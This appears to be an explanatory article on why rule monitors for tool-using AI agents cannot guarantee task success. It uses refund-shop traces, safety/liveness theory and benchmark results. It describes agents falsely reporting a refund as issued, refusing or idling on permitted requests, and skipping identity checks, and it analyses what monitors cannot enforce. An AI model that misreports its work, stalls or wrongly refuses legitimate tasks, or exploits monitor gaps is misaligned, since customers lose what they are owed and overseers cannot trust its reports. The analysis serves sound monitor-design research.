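# Why an AI agent can follow every rule and still fail its task

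## Traces, rules and tasks: the terms and one example

A tool-using agent is a program in which a large language model works on a request by writing text and calling software functions (tools). An online shop's agent might have separate tools for looking up orders, cancelling them and issuing refunds. The model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message or a tool call. If it writes a call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. This loop repeats until the agent or the customer ends the exchange.

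Tool calls can move money and delete records, so developers often place a second program between the model and its tools. This program, a rule monitor, checks each action against a list of rules and may block it. A rule is a condition on what the agent may do, or must do first, that a program can check using the record of the run. A run is compliant if the agent breaks no rules during it. An agent can follow every rule and still fail to give a customer the refund they wanted.

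### The trace and the state

A run's trace is the ordered record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The state is the contents of the database, files or accounts that the tools act on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked". That message is part of the trace, but the customer can fly only if the state includes a reservation in the database.

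Some parts of a trace are good evidence about the state. If the refund tool returned a record number and an amount, a refund of that amount very likely exists. The agent's own account is much weaker evidence, since the model can write that it issued a refund whether or not it called the tool. A lookup doesn't change the database, so the trace is needed to tell whether the agent checked the customer's identity before it opened her order.

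### A rule monitor at work: AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing rules and a monitor that enforces them. Their opening example is an assistant with access to a user's money. The user asks it to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son, and that transfer should go through without fuss. But the user may also have a new colleague named Bob, and money should not go to him by mistake. The rule for this case is five short lines:

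```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here any attempt to make a transfer. The check is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. The exclamation mark negates it, so the condition holds when the recipient is not a family member. The enforcement is what the monitor does when the condition holds, which here is to pause the agent and ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, launch a preset action, or return the model to its planning step with a notice that it was about to break a rule.

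Formally, a rule is a triple $(\eta, P, E)$ of a triggering event, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcements. At step $i$ the agent violates the rule if $\eta$ occurs and every predicate $p \in P$ returns true on the user's request $u$ and the trajectory $\tau_i$, which is the trace up to that step. For rules about actions, the predicates also receive the agent's planned action, so the monitor can step in before the agent carries it out. A change in the state can also trigger a rule, as can the agent's declaration that it has finished. That declaration would be a natural point to check whether the task is done, but none of the rules that Wang and colleagues write out in full uses it as a trigger.

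The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. A code-writing agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The paper's counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333. After inspecting the flagged attempts, the researchers let 58 through as harmless. The paper's headline claim is that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but 333 is only 79% of 422. The higher figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent ran code that did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for.

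The second agent controlled a robotic arm in a household. Without the monitor, it carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. With the monitor, it carried out no dangerous instructions in any category. The third agent drove a car through eight scenarios in which it would otherwise have broken a traffic law or collided with something, and under the rules it complied in all eight. In two of them, the car's fault was getting stuck behind an obstacle, so a rule in AgentSpec can make an agent act as well as stop it from acting. Checking the predicates took under three milliseconds on average, while the runs took roughly ten to twenty-five seconds.

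Almost all of these figures measure prevented harm, but one measures finished work. On harmless household tasks, the robot agent's completion rate fell from 58.62% without the monitor to 54.26% with it. Wang and colleagues call the drop "perhaps acceptable", and it is small. The low completion rate matters more here than the drop. In an experiment where the monitor stopped every dangerous action, the agent left nearly half of the harmless tasks undone, and it left over 40% undone even without the monitor. The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it banned all pouring, so an agent that obeyed the rule would avoid spills but could not water houseplants.

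Many rules concern the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a stricter monitor for such rules. Under one of its rules for a shop, the agent may call the tool that opens an order's details only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it returned owns the order. Agent-C checks whether the trace would still satisfy the rules with the proposed call added to the end. An agent complies if its trace satisfies the rules at every step.

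Kamath and colleagues fault earlier monitors for checking only the actions already executed. This is slightly unfair to AgentSpec, which also evaluates the planned action. But both AgentSpec and Agent-C check only the actions so far and one proposed call, while whether the customer gets her money is settled later. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, and requirements that something eventually happen liveness properties. With Agent-C in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 100% of the retail and airline tests and completed 75.2% of the tasks.

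### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Task success means that what the user asked for has actually happened, within the limits the user set. Testing for it starts with writing postconditions, which are statements about the state after the run that must be true if the task succeeded. An outcome check is a test meant to establish that the postconditions hold, though it is often weaker than they are.

The best-known outcome checks for customer-service agents are in τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024. It covers two domains, a retailer and an airline. The agent receives tools that read and write a database, and a written policy that sets out the business's rules in ordinary language. Under the retail policy, for example, the agent must confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. A second language model plays the customer from a script.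 When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the final database with a target, the database that correct handling of the request would have produced.

Another check covers what the agent told the customer, such as a flight time she needed to know. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses the airline and retail tasks of the successor benchmark, counts a run as a pass only if it satisfies both this check and the database check. Neither check goes through the policy step by step, so they can miss a breach that doesn't affect the database.

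*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps these two domains, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and adds a third, telecom, in which the customer has tools too. In this domain, the customer's phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk her through it. The benchmark's formal model separates trace from state by dividing the overall situation into a history of everything the two parties did and wrote, and a world state made up of the company's database and the customer's phone.

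The telecom tasks express postconditions in code. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it, one or more tool calls that repair it, and a function that tests the result. For example, one fault turns airplane mode on, the repair toggles it off, and the test asserts that the phone's service status is "connected". A program confirms that each task is solvable and that it stays unsolved until every repair is made. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The agent passes if all the assertions hold at the end, whatever steps it took.

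Other τ²-bench tasks can use other criteria: the database comparison, the check on what the agent told the customer, a plain-language statement about the conversation ("the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), or a search of the trace for particular actions. So "passed τ²-bench" means slightly different things in different domains.

The scores are somewhat noisy because the simulated customer makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators check sample conversations, and the annotators found such mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations, 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 12% of the retail conversations, 13% of the airline ones and 6% of the telecom ones, they made the task impossible, so failures in those conversations are not evidence about the agent.

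Agents also vary from run to run, so many papers report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of about 42%. In March 2026 Sierra released another edition, τ³-bench, with tests for voice calls and for searching company documents. It also corrects the older domains, so scores from different editions may be based on slightly different tasks.

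### One refund, six traces

Suppose a customer writes to a shop. She wants to cancel order A17, for which she paid $120, and get the money back. The agent can look up a customer, open an order, cancel it and issue a refund. It works under four rules:

1. Identify the customer before touching an order.
2. Get a yes from the customer before making any change.
3. Never refund more than the customer paid.
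4. Never touch another customer's records.

The task has three postconditions: order A17 is cancelled, the customer has a refund of exactly $120 for it, and nothing else in the database has changed. The third is a frame condition, which means that anything the task did not authorise the agent to change must be as it was before.

Here are six ways the run could go. The fourth column gives the result of a lazy outcome check, which tests only whether a refund record exists for the order.

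| Trace | What the agent does | Keeps the rules | A refund record exists | Postconditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identifies the customer, gets her yes, cancels the order, refunds $120 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Greets the customer and ends the conversation | yes | no | no |
| C | As in A, but refunds $12 | yes | yes | no |
| D | Identifies her, gets her yes, cancels the order, tells her the refund is on its way, never calls the refund tool | yes | no | no |
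| E | As in A, but creates a refund record for $0 | yes | yes | no |
| F | Gets her yes, cancels the order and refunds $120 without identifying her | no | yes | yes |

Five of the six traces comply, and in four of those five the customer doesn't get her $120.

In trace B, the agent only says hello. All four rules apply only when the agent touches an order, changes something or pays out money, so the monitor has nothing to check. This is vacuous compliance, in which a conditional rule counts as satisfied because its condition never arose.

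The $12 refund and the $0 refund get through for a different reason. In AgentSpec's notation the third rule might look like this:

```
rule @cap_refund
trigger issue_refund
check refund_exceeds_amount_paid
enforce stop
end
```

Here the trigger does fire. The monitor compares the refund with the $120 that the customer paid. The predicate is false for $12 and $0, as it is for $120, so the call goes ahead. The rule sets a maximum refund but no minimum. If the second rule were tightened to require the customer's yes to the exact amount, both C and E would break it, but the agent that greets her and leaves would still comply.

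Trace D is a false success, in which the agent reports that the task is complete although the state shows otherwise. None of the four rules requires what the agent writes to be true. This may be the worst of the compliant runs for the customer, because she believes her money is coming and has no reason to write again.

Trace F is the reverse case. The database ends up exactly as it does in trace A, so a τ-bench-style comparison with the target would pass it. Only the trace shows that the agent never established who the user was. A run that passes the outcome check even though the agent broke a rule is a corrupt success. The result is right by luck, because the same calls would have cancelled somebody else's order if a stranger had typed in the same order number.

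Kamath and colleagues describe a real run with this fault, on a τ-bench task in which a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. The agent was running under DynaGuard, a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether the agent's output follows the policy. The agent opened her order using only the order number, without authenticating her, and read her the details. Agent-C, which had an explicit identification rule, blocked the same call until the agent had looked her up.

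## Why obeying prohibitions does not entail reaching a goal

In trace B the agent greets the customer and leaves, and all four of the shop's rules hold. A fifth rule of the same form would not help. The proof takes three lines, and computer scientists worked out the theory behind it decades before language-model agents existed.

### The empty trace

Each of the four rules either forbids an action ("never refund more than the customer paid") or sets a condition on one ("identify the customer before touching an order"). A trace can break such a rule only if the agent takes the action in question. The empty trace ($\varepsilon$) contains no actions, so it satisfies all four rules. But the task requires a change. When the customer writes in, order A17 is open and she has no refund. The empty trace leaves both facts as they are, so it is not a success.

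Let $C$ be the set of compliant traces and $G$ the set of traces after which the postconditions are true. Then

$$\varepsilon \in C, \qquad \varepsilon \notin G, \qquad \text{therefore} \quad C \not\subseteq G.$$

Trace B is empty except for a greeting. No rule concerns greetings, and a greeting doesn't cancel an order, so trace B lies in $C$ and outside $G$, just as $\varepsilon$ does. Adding prohibitions would make $C$ smaller, but $\varepsilon$ would stay in it no matter how many the developer added.

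The second premise is false if a colleague cancelled and refunded A17 the day before, or if the shop's policy forbids this refund. In either case, an agent that changes nothing in the database leaves it in the right state. The argument therefore applies only to tasks whose postconditions are false at the start.

Designers of monitors rely on the first premise. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the empty trace complies with the rules, so does every run that Agent-C brings to a normal end. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows why a condition like this is needed. A monitor stops a program early or alters what it does. If even the empty sequence of actions broke the rules, the monitor would have nothing acceptable to let through.

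### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) introduced the standard vocabulary for this. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that ends repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and the bad thing must be irremediable. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_i$ (its first $i$ states) that no continuation $\beta$ can bring back into $P$:

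$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

The shop's cap on refunds is a safety property because violating it is permanent, whether or not the violation causes harm. Once the agent has refunded $130 for a $120 order, nothing it does later can change the fact that it refunded too much.

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen, and it is never too late for it. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that lies in $P$:

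$$\forall \alpha \;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"The customer eventually receives a refund" is a liveness property, provided the refund tool keeps working. Even after forty turns of small talk, the agent's next call could still be the refund. So no record of an unfinished run, however long, is proof that the run has failed.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of one of each. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. For any property $P$, let $\bar P$ be the set of executions whose every finite beginning can still be continued into $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. The executions in $\bar P$ but outside $P$ never satisfy $P$, even though success remains possible after every finite beginning. Let the liveness property $L$ be the set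 of all executions except these. Then $P = \bar P \cap L$, since removing these executions from $\bar P$ leaves $P$.

It remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning $\alpha$. If some continuation of $\alpha$ lies in $P$, it also lies in $L$. If none does, all continuations of $\alpha$ lie outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$. Either way, $\alpha$ has a continuation in $L$.

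The refund task splits in the same way. Its safety half is to avoid mistakes that make success permanently impossible, such as permanently deleting another customer's record or, if the shop has no way to reverse a refund, paying out $130. Trace B makes no such mistake. With its last state repeated forever, it is in $\bar P$ but outside $P$, because success is possible at every point but never happens. Trace C, with its $12 refund, is also in this group if the shop allows a second refund of $108. A monitor that perfectly enforced the safety half of the task would allow both traces.

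### What a halting monitor can enforce

Fifteen years later, Schneider (2000) asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls and much of the protection in operating systems work this way.

Schneider derives three constraints from how such a mechanism operates. It observes one execution at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single executions. It has no information about later steps, and the program might stop before reaching them, so it cannot allow an unacceptable beginning that those steps might put right. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three constraints is a safety property.

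Suppose a developer wants the monitor to guarantee a refund after every cancellation. Just after the cancel call, traces A and D look the same, with the order cancelled and no refund yet. Stopping the agent at this point would prevent the refund in trace A, but letting it continue allows trace D, where the refund never comes. Waiting another step doesn't help, since the same choice comes up again.

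Schneider gives a similar example, in which a customer pays for a service and the policy forbids the seller to do anything except deliver it. The monitor can block every other action, but the seller can still stop and do nothing. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, so no monitor of this type can enforce it.

Agent monitors are usually less drastic than this. Many return an error message and let the model try something else. Schneider found that also allowing a monitor to notify the program does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

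*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reaches a similar result for tool-using agents. Ray's monitor is a gate that receives each proposed call before it runs and can allow it, block it or replace it with another. It must never let a violation through and never interfere with a compliant run. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and the ability to replace calls doesn't let it enforce any additional policies. It can't enforce "Every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", because it can't undo a payment that has already been made, and blocking the payment would interfere with a run in which the confirmation was about to follow. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly credits monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C with "only one-step or short-horizon guarantees".

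In Ray's model, a blocked call has no effect on the outside world, so blocking can never cause a violation. Schneider had noted more generally that a mechanism enforcing a stricter policy also enforces every looser one. The strictest policy forbids every execution. Ligatti and colleagues exclude that policy because even the empty sequence would violate it, so the strictest policy a monitor can enforce is the one that allows only the empty sequence.

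Statistical guarantees have the same loophole. A developer can calibrate a model that judges tool calls so that the risk of an unsafe run stays below a chosen level, but a judge that blocks everything also meets the target. Ray calibrated 23 judge models on 132 test instructions, and at a target of 5% every one of them got a threshold that blocked everything. The small sample probably explains much of this, since only 35 of the instructions were malicious and each calibration used about half of those. More data could have allowed the judges to be more permissive, but the guarantee would not have required it.

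### Partial and total correctness

Programmers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the notation $\{b\}\,S\,\{c\}$ to describe what a program achieves, where $b$ is a condition on the state before program $S$ runs and $c$ is a condition on the state afterwards. Under partial correctness, if $S$ starts in a state satisfying $b$ and terminates, then the final state satisfies $c$. This allows a program that never ends or that aborts, as *Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (2021) points out. Total correctness also requires $S$ to terminate.

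A program that loops forever is partially correct for every postcondition, because it never reaches a final state that could be wrong. It would count as partially correct whether it was meant to sort a list or calculate a payroll. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) explains that this weaker notion of correctness is still useful because no general procedure can decide whether a program terminates.

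The two kinds of correctness also need different proofs. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) gives a separate proof system for each, with different rules for while-loops. To prove a safety property, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove termination, one typically finds a quantity that shrinks with every pass through the loop and cannot shrink forever. Alpern and Schneider classify partial correctness as a safety property and termination as a liveness property, and total correctness is the intersection of the two.

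The parallel with agents is close but not perfect. Trace B ends without a refund, so it isn't even partially correct. The shop's four rules are weaker than partial correctness because none of them concerns the state in which the run ends. An agent that keeps asking the customer clarifying questions corresponds to the endless loop.

### Deadlines

Developers could add a time limit, such as "Refund the customer within 30 turns." This rule is a safety property because once turn 31 begins without a refund, no later action can make the refund on time. An idle agent will break the rule if the conversation goes on long enough. So the first premise of the empty-trace argument fails for deadlines, which restrict how long the agent may go without acting.

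But the violation shows up only at turn 31. At turn 10, an agent about to issue the refund and an agent that will never issue it both have clean records. Trace B ends after a turn or two, so if the count stops when the conversation does, it never reaches turn 31. A record without violations can mean that the agent met the deadline or that the deadline has not yet passed. A monitor that reports only "violation" or "no violation" does not distinguish these cases. It needs a third verdict for duties that are still open, and something has to settle them when the run ends.

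A monitor that can detect a missed deadline may still be unable to prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One policy in the paper requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Suppose three ticks pass after a request without a delivery. The monitor has to accept this, because a delivery could still arrive in time. A fourth tick then violates the policy, and the monitor could not have prevented that tick even by stopping the program.

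Another of their policies forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failure. It also involves time, but it is enforceable. The monitor can't control the failure or the clock, but it can refuse the login, and only a login can break the policy. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable by halting if and only if every violation is due to a controllable action, a program can decide whether a finite trace can still be part of a compliant run, and the empty trace complies.

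Schneider had already noticed that a monitor that works by halting the program can't enforce a deadline in seconds, but can enforce one in execution steps by stopping the program before the count runs out. If the shop counts only the agent's turns, the monitor can shut the agent down after turn 29. The agent has missed no deadline, but the customer still hasn't received the money. If the shop counts hours, or includes the customer's own messages, halting the agent doesn't stop the count, so the monitor can only report the delay.

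### Monitors that insert and suppress actions

Schneider's result concerns monitors that stop a program. Ligatti and colleagues study a stronger kind, called edit automata. These can insert actions of their own or suppress a program's action while making it appear to the program that the action went through.

A monitor with both powers could enforce "no cancellation without a refund" if it controlled both the cancel and refund calls. When the agent calls the cancel tool, the monitor holds the call back and returns a success message. If the refund call follows, it carries out both. In trace D the refund call never comes, so the monitor never releases the cancellation and A17 stays open. The customer is better off than if she had lost both the order and the money, but she still doesn't have what she asked for.

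Edit automata can enforce a large class of policies that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Under such a policy, an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid beginnings. Roughly, the run must keep returning to points where everything so far is valid, as a series of transactions does each time one completes. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

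A program can obey a policy of eventually closing every resource it opens and still never reach a moment when nothing is open. This happens if it always opens the next resource before closing the last one. Similarly, an agent handling several refunds at once could eventually finish each one but always have another half finished.

Edit automata cannot enforce the policy "the run must contain action $a$", because the empty sequence violates it and a program that proposes no actions gives the monitor no step to react to. Ligatti and colleagues make the policy enforceable by weakening it to require only that a program that takes any action eventually perform an audit. Trace B would satisfy this weaker policy if its greeting were removed, because it would then contain no actions.

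A monitor could also insert the missing refund. In trace D, it could pay out $120 after the cancellation. AgentSpec allows something similar, since its rules can launch preset actions. To insert the right refund, the monitor has to identify which order the customer meant and how much she is owed. The developer has then built the goal into the monitor, which does part of the agent's job.

Monitors also have practical limits. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply, because nobody will reply to an email that was never sent. Some actions have a different effect if they happen later, and others need secret keys that the monitor lacks. In the shop, an agent that has received a false success message may tell the customer her order is cancelled, and the monitor can't take back the agent's message once she has read it.

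### Rules that an idle agent breaks

Suppose the shop adds a fifth rule, that the agent must pass the case to a human if the customer reports fraud. The customer triggers this rule, so the agent can't avoid it by doing nothing. Alpern and Schneider use the term "leads-to" for properties that require every event of one type to be followed eventually by an event of another. The empty trace still satisfies the rule because nobody has reported fraud in it, but a trace in which the customer reports fraud and the agent says goodbye violates it.

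*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plan against formal rules before any tool runs, and then monitors each call. One of its rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it, to confirm the result. This rule also demands an action, and a monitor that only judges each call as it arrives can't guarantee that the action will happen. Soteria looks for the follow-up on every path through the plan that ends in completion, and checks again for unmet duties when the task ends. But the agent controls whether the rule applies, because it only has to read a file back if it has written to one. It can therefore keep the rule by doing nothing, which is the same vacuous compliance as in trace B.

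In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents leave out actions that security requires. In one case, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to add a "Remember me" option to the login of a web application for managing backups. Its code passed the functional tests, but the model never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an expired cookie would still work.

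They then analysed runs by two models on SusVibes, a set of coding tasks with separate tests for function and security. They counted only runs that passed the functional tests, and had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, label the causes of each security failure. For GLM-5.3, 80.77% of these runs failed the security tests. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled a missing action as a cause in 56.92% of all the counted runs and a forbidden action in 30.00%, with some runs in both groups. About half of the runs therefore failed the security tests with no forbidden action labelled as a cause. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a missing action was labelled as a cause in 45.60% of the runs and a forbidden one in 33.52%.

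These percentages depend on one model's judgement, and the distinction between missing and forbidden actions is partly a matter of wording. "The agent left out the expiry check" and "the agent wrote a login that accepts expired sessions" describe the same code, and a rule against insecure logins would make the omission a violation. The failures are still real, and a monitor that checks only whether each action is allowed could easily miss them. Feng and colleagues also tested how well 14 existing models spot missing actions, using 240 runs that two software engineers had reviewed. The best of these models found 48.97% of the missing actions, and a model the researchers trained for the purpose found 57.52%.

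Once the triggering event occurs, an agent that does nothing violates duties like these. But it can fulfill them without doing what the user asked. For example, it could pass the fraud report to a human, as the fifth rule requires, and still ignore the customer's request for a refund.

### Writing the goal as a rule

However, the theory also allows the triggering event to be the request itself, as in "if the customer asks for a refund that she is entitled to, issue it". A rule can also express the goal by restricting when the agent may finish, as in "end the conversation only if the three postconditions hold". In AgentSpec, a developer could set this rule to trigger when the agent declares that it has finished.

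A halting monitor can enforce the finishing rule by blocking the agent's attempt to end the run. Traces B, C, D and E would all break the rule. But the rule amounts to partial correctness, because an agent that never tries to finish doesn't break it and can keep asking for the order number until someone stops it. To rule that out, the developer also needs a deadline for the refund. Any run that lasts past the deadline and follows both rules must include the refund. Together the rules describe success, but the monitor can't make the agent achieve it. If there is no refund by turn 30, the monitor can keep the run open or close it, and neither gets the customer her refund.

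The finishing rule also has to allow for refusals. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the plan for cancelling a flight reservation may end with the reservation either cancelled or left unchanged because the airline's policy doesn't permit cancellation. An agent faced with an impossible request could never finish without the second option, but allowing it means a further check is needed to catch agents that wrongly decide a request is impossible.

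He and colleagues count a run as successful only if it breaks no rules and leaves the environment as the task intended. Their results come close to a direct test of the empty-trace argument, because no run with their system, Soteria, broke a rule. They tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, and success rates with Soteria still ranged from 9.3%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of file and terminal tasks, to 90.4%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks of τ²-bench.

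Less strict set-ups show the same gap. He and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the retail tasks with three monitors other than Soteria and with no monitor. In each case, over 90% of runs had no violations, but fewer than 40% were both compliant and successful. With Soteria, that share rose to 45.6%.

"No violations" here means no violations of the 24 to 41 formulas that the researchers wrote for each benchmark, some of which they corrected while checking the results. Some of the failures may also be due to the simulated customer, whose mistakes sometimes make a task impossible, but neither this nor the limits of the formulas explains a gap this large.

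The empty trace proves that compliant failure is possible but not how often it happens, and one could object that nobody deploys an agent that does nothing. If $A$ is the set of traces that a particular agent produces, the practical question is whether $C \cap A \subseteq G$. A diligent agent might never produce anything like $\varepsilon$, but then our confidence that it will reach the goal comes from knowing the agent, not from its compliance. In He and colleagues' experiments, all twelve combinations of model and benchmark produced compliant failures.

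Compliance alone is enough only when $C \subseteq G$, meaning that every finished run that follows the rules also satisfies the postconditions. Any finished run that fails then lies outside $G$, and therefore outside $C$, so it breaks at least one rule. Checking the rules therefore catches every failed run, as an outcome check should, though it may also reject some successful runs, such as trace F. Rules that only forbid the agent's actions or set conditions on them can't guarantee success, because the empty trace satisfies them. At least one rule must require a result, for example by comparing the refund record with the $120 that the customer is owed. To write that rule, the developer must already have worked out what the state should be when the task is done.

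## Compliant traces in which the agent does nothing useful

Trace B, in which the agent greets the customer and leaves, is the simplest compliant failure. An agent can achieve just as little in a long conversation with dozens of tool calls. But an agent that changes nothing may have done its job if the customer asked for something the shop doesn't owe her.

### Four runs that leave the database unchanged

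All of these runs keep the shop's four rules, and in all of them the database ends as it began.

| Kind of run | What happens | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | A customer wants her $120 back. The agent greets her and ends the conversation. | no |
| Looping | The agent identifies her, then opens order A17 again and again until it runs out of turns. | no |
| Wrong refusal | The agent tells her that it can't refund A17, although the shop owes her the money. | no |
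| Right refusal | A customer wants $200 back on a $120 order. The agent declines and explains why. | yes |

Refusals are the hardest to classify because the agent can act the same way whether a refusal is right or wrong. Suppose the shop gives refunds for 30 days, and the agent tells two customers, one with a 40-day-old order and one with a 10-day-old order, that their orders are too old. The agent makes the same calls and writes the same message in both conversations, but only the first customer gets a correct answer.

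An agent that refuses every refund obeys the prohibition "never refund an order more than 30 days old", even when it wrongly turns away a customer with a newer order. To catch that mistake, the developer needs a rule that requires a result, such as "refund any order up to 30 days old if the customer asks".

Checking the final database can also fail to catch an agent that does nothing. When no refund is due, such an agent leaves the database in the right state, so it can pass some τ-bench tasks without answering the customer.

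Loops are hard to recognise while they are happening, because the agent might still finish the task. Some begin when a monitor blocks a call and the agent keeps retrying it.

### Vacuous compliance and how to detect it

The shop's first rule is to identify the customer before touching an order. For a trace whose steps are numbered $1, 2, 3, \dots$, it can be written as

$$\varphi: \quad \forall i\; \bigl(\text{touch}_i \rightarrow \exists j < i:\ \text{identify}_j\bigr).$$

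The agent must identify the customer at some step before it touches any order. In trace B, the agent never touches an order ($\text{touch}_i$ is false at every step), so it complies vacuously, without having identified anyone.

Engineers who check hardware and software designs ran into this problem in the 1990s. They use model checkers, which are programs that determine whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. A typical formula requires that an acknowledgment follow every request. A design passes this test if a fault prevents it from ever sending a request. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) points out that most tools gave engineers no evidence to examine when a design passed, even though an error in the model or the formula could have caused the pass.

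Beer and colleagues had already proposed a way to catch such cases. The idea is to ask whether some part of the formula could be replaced without altering the verdict. Let $M$ be the thing under test, which can be a single trace or a whole system, and let $\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \xi]$ be the formula $\varphi$ with its part $\psi$ replaced by $\xi$. Then $M$ satisfies $\varphi$ vacuously if it satisfies $\varphi$ and, for some part $\psi$,

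$$M \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \xi] \quad \text{for every } \xi.$$

Nobody has to try every replacement. In the shop's rule, the part about identification stands to the right of the arrow, so the replacement that makes the rule hardest to satisfy is "false". If the rule survives that, it survives anything. The result is

$$\forall i\; \neg\,\text{touch}_i,$$

which means that the agent never touches an order. Trace B satisfies this stricter rule too, so the part about identification played no role in its compliance. Trace A breaks the stricter rule, because the agent cancels an order. It satisfies the original rule only because the agent identified the customer first.

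Beer and colleagues' method also produces a behaviour called an interesting witness, which satisfies the formula non-vacuously. Trace A is such a witness for the identification rule. If a developer searches a thousand compliant runs and finds no witness, the runs provide no evidence that the agent would identify a customer before opening her order.

Researchers who study business processes apply the same distinction to event logs, which are records of what a company's staff and software did. Event logs resemble agent traces more closely than a model of a chip does. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues explain in *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log* that a recorded process can fulfil a constraint in two ways: either something activates the constraint and the process respects it, or nothing activates it. They call the second case vacuous satisfaction and consider it clearly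 less interesting. Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016) write in *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining* that much of the literature in their field relies on activation to tell the two cases apart.

Vacuity isn't always a fault. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite reports that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass they find as a problem. If a customer only wants to know the shop's opening hours, a good run touches no order, so it satisfies the identification rule vacuously. A vacuity check can identify runs that give no evidence about a rule, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should have acted in them.

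### Compliance where the rule applied

Suppose a monitor has checked 200 runs against the identification rule and found no violation in 190 of them. But the agent touched an order in only 40 runs, and all 10 violations are among those. The two ways of calculating compliance give

$$\frac{190}{200} = 95\% \quad \text{over all runs}, \qquad \frac{30}{40} = 75\% \quad \text{where the rule applied}.$$

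The agent had no opportunity to break the rule in the other 160 runs. The 75% figure is the better guide to how it treats customers whose orders it opens, because it skipped the identity check in a quarter of those runs.

An agent can raise its compliance over all runs by doing less. Suppose a new version acts on an order in only 20 of the 200 runs and skips the check in 5 of them. Compliance over all runs rises to 97.5%, but compliance where the rule applied is still 75%, so the agent is no more careful than before. It also serves half as many of the customers who need something done to an order.

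The lower figure rests on 40 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 86%. It also depends on what the developer treats as the trigger. "Identify the customer before touching an order" is logically the same as "while the customer is unidentified, touch no order", but the second wording seems to make an unidentified customer the trigger. Nearly every conversation starts with one, so the figure goes back up to about 95%. It is safer to count the runs in which the agent took the restricted action. AgentSpec's notation makes this easy because each rule names its triggering event.

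Neither percentage measures how many of the 160 untouched orders the agent should have dealt with, which can only be determined from the customers' requests. If 100 of the 200 customers wanted a change to an order, the agent never started on at least 60 of their requests.

### The same request in two worlds

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, built a test in which never acting counts as a failure. Each task has two simulated worlds with the same request and available actions. They differ in one fact that matters for the policy, such as whether someone has approved a payment. In the benign world the agent may go ahead, but in the risky world a prerequisite is missing. The agent picks one of three prepared scripts, and a program runs that script in both worlds.

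| Script | Benign world | Risky world |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the prerequisite check, then execute | task done | task done, no violation |
| Execute directly | task done | violation |
| No action | task not done | task not done, no violation |

If the test counted only violations in the risky world, an agent that did nothing would score as well as one that went through the check. Also counting completed tasks distinguishes the two.

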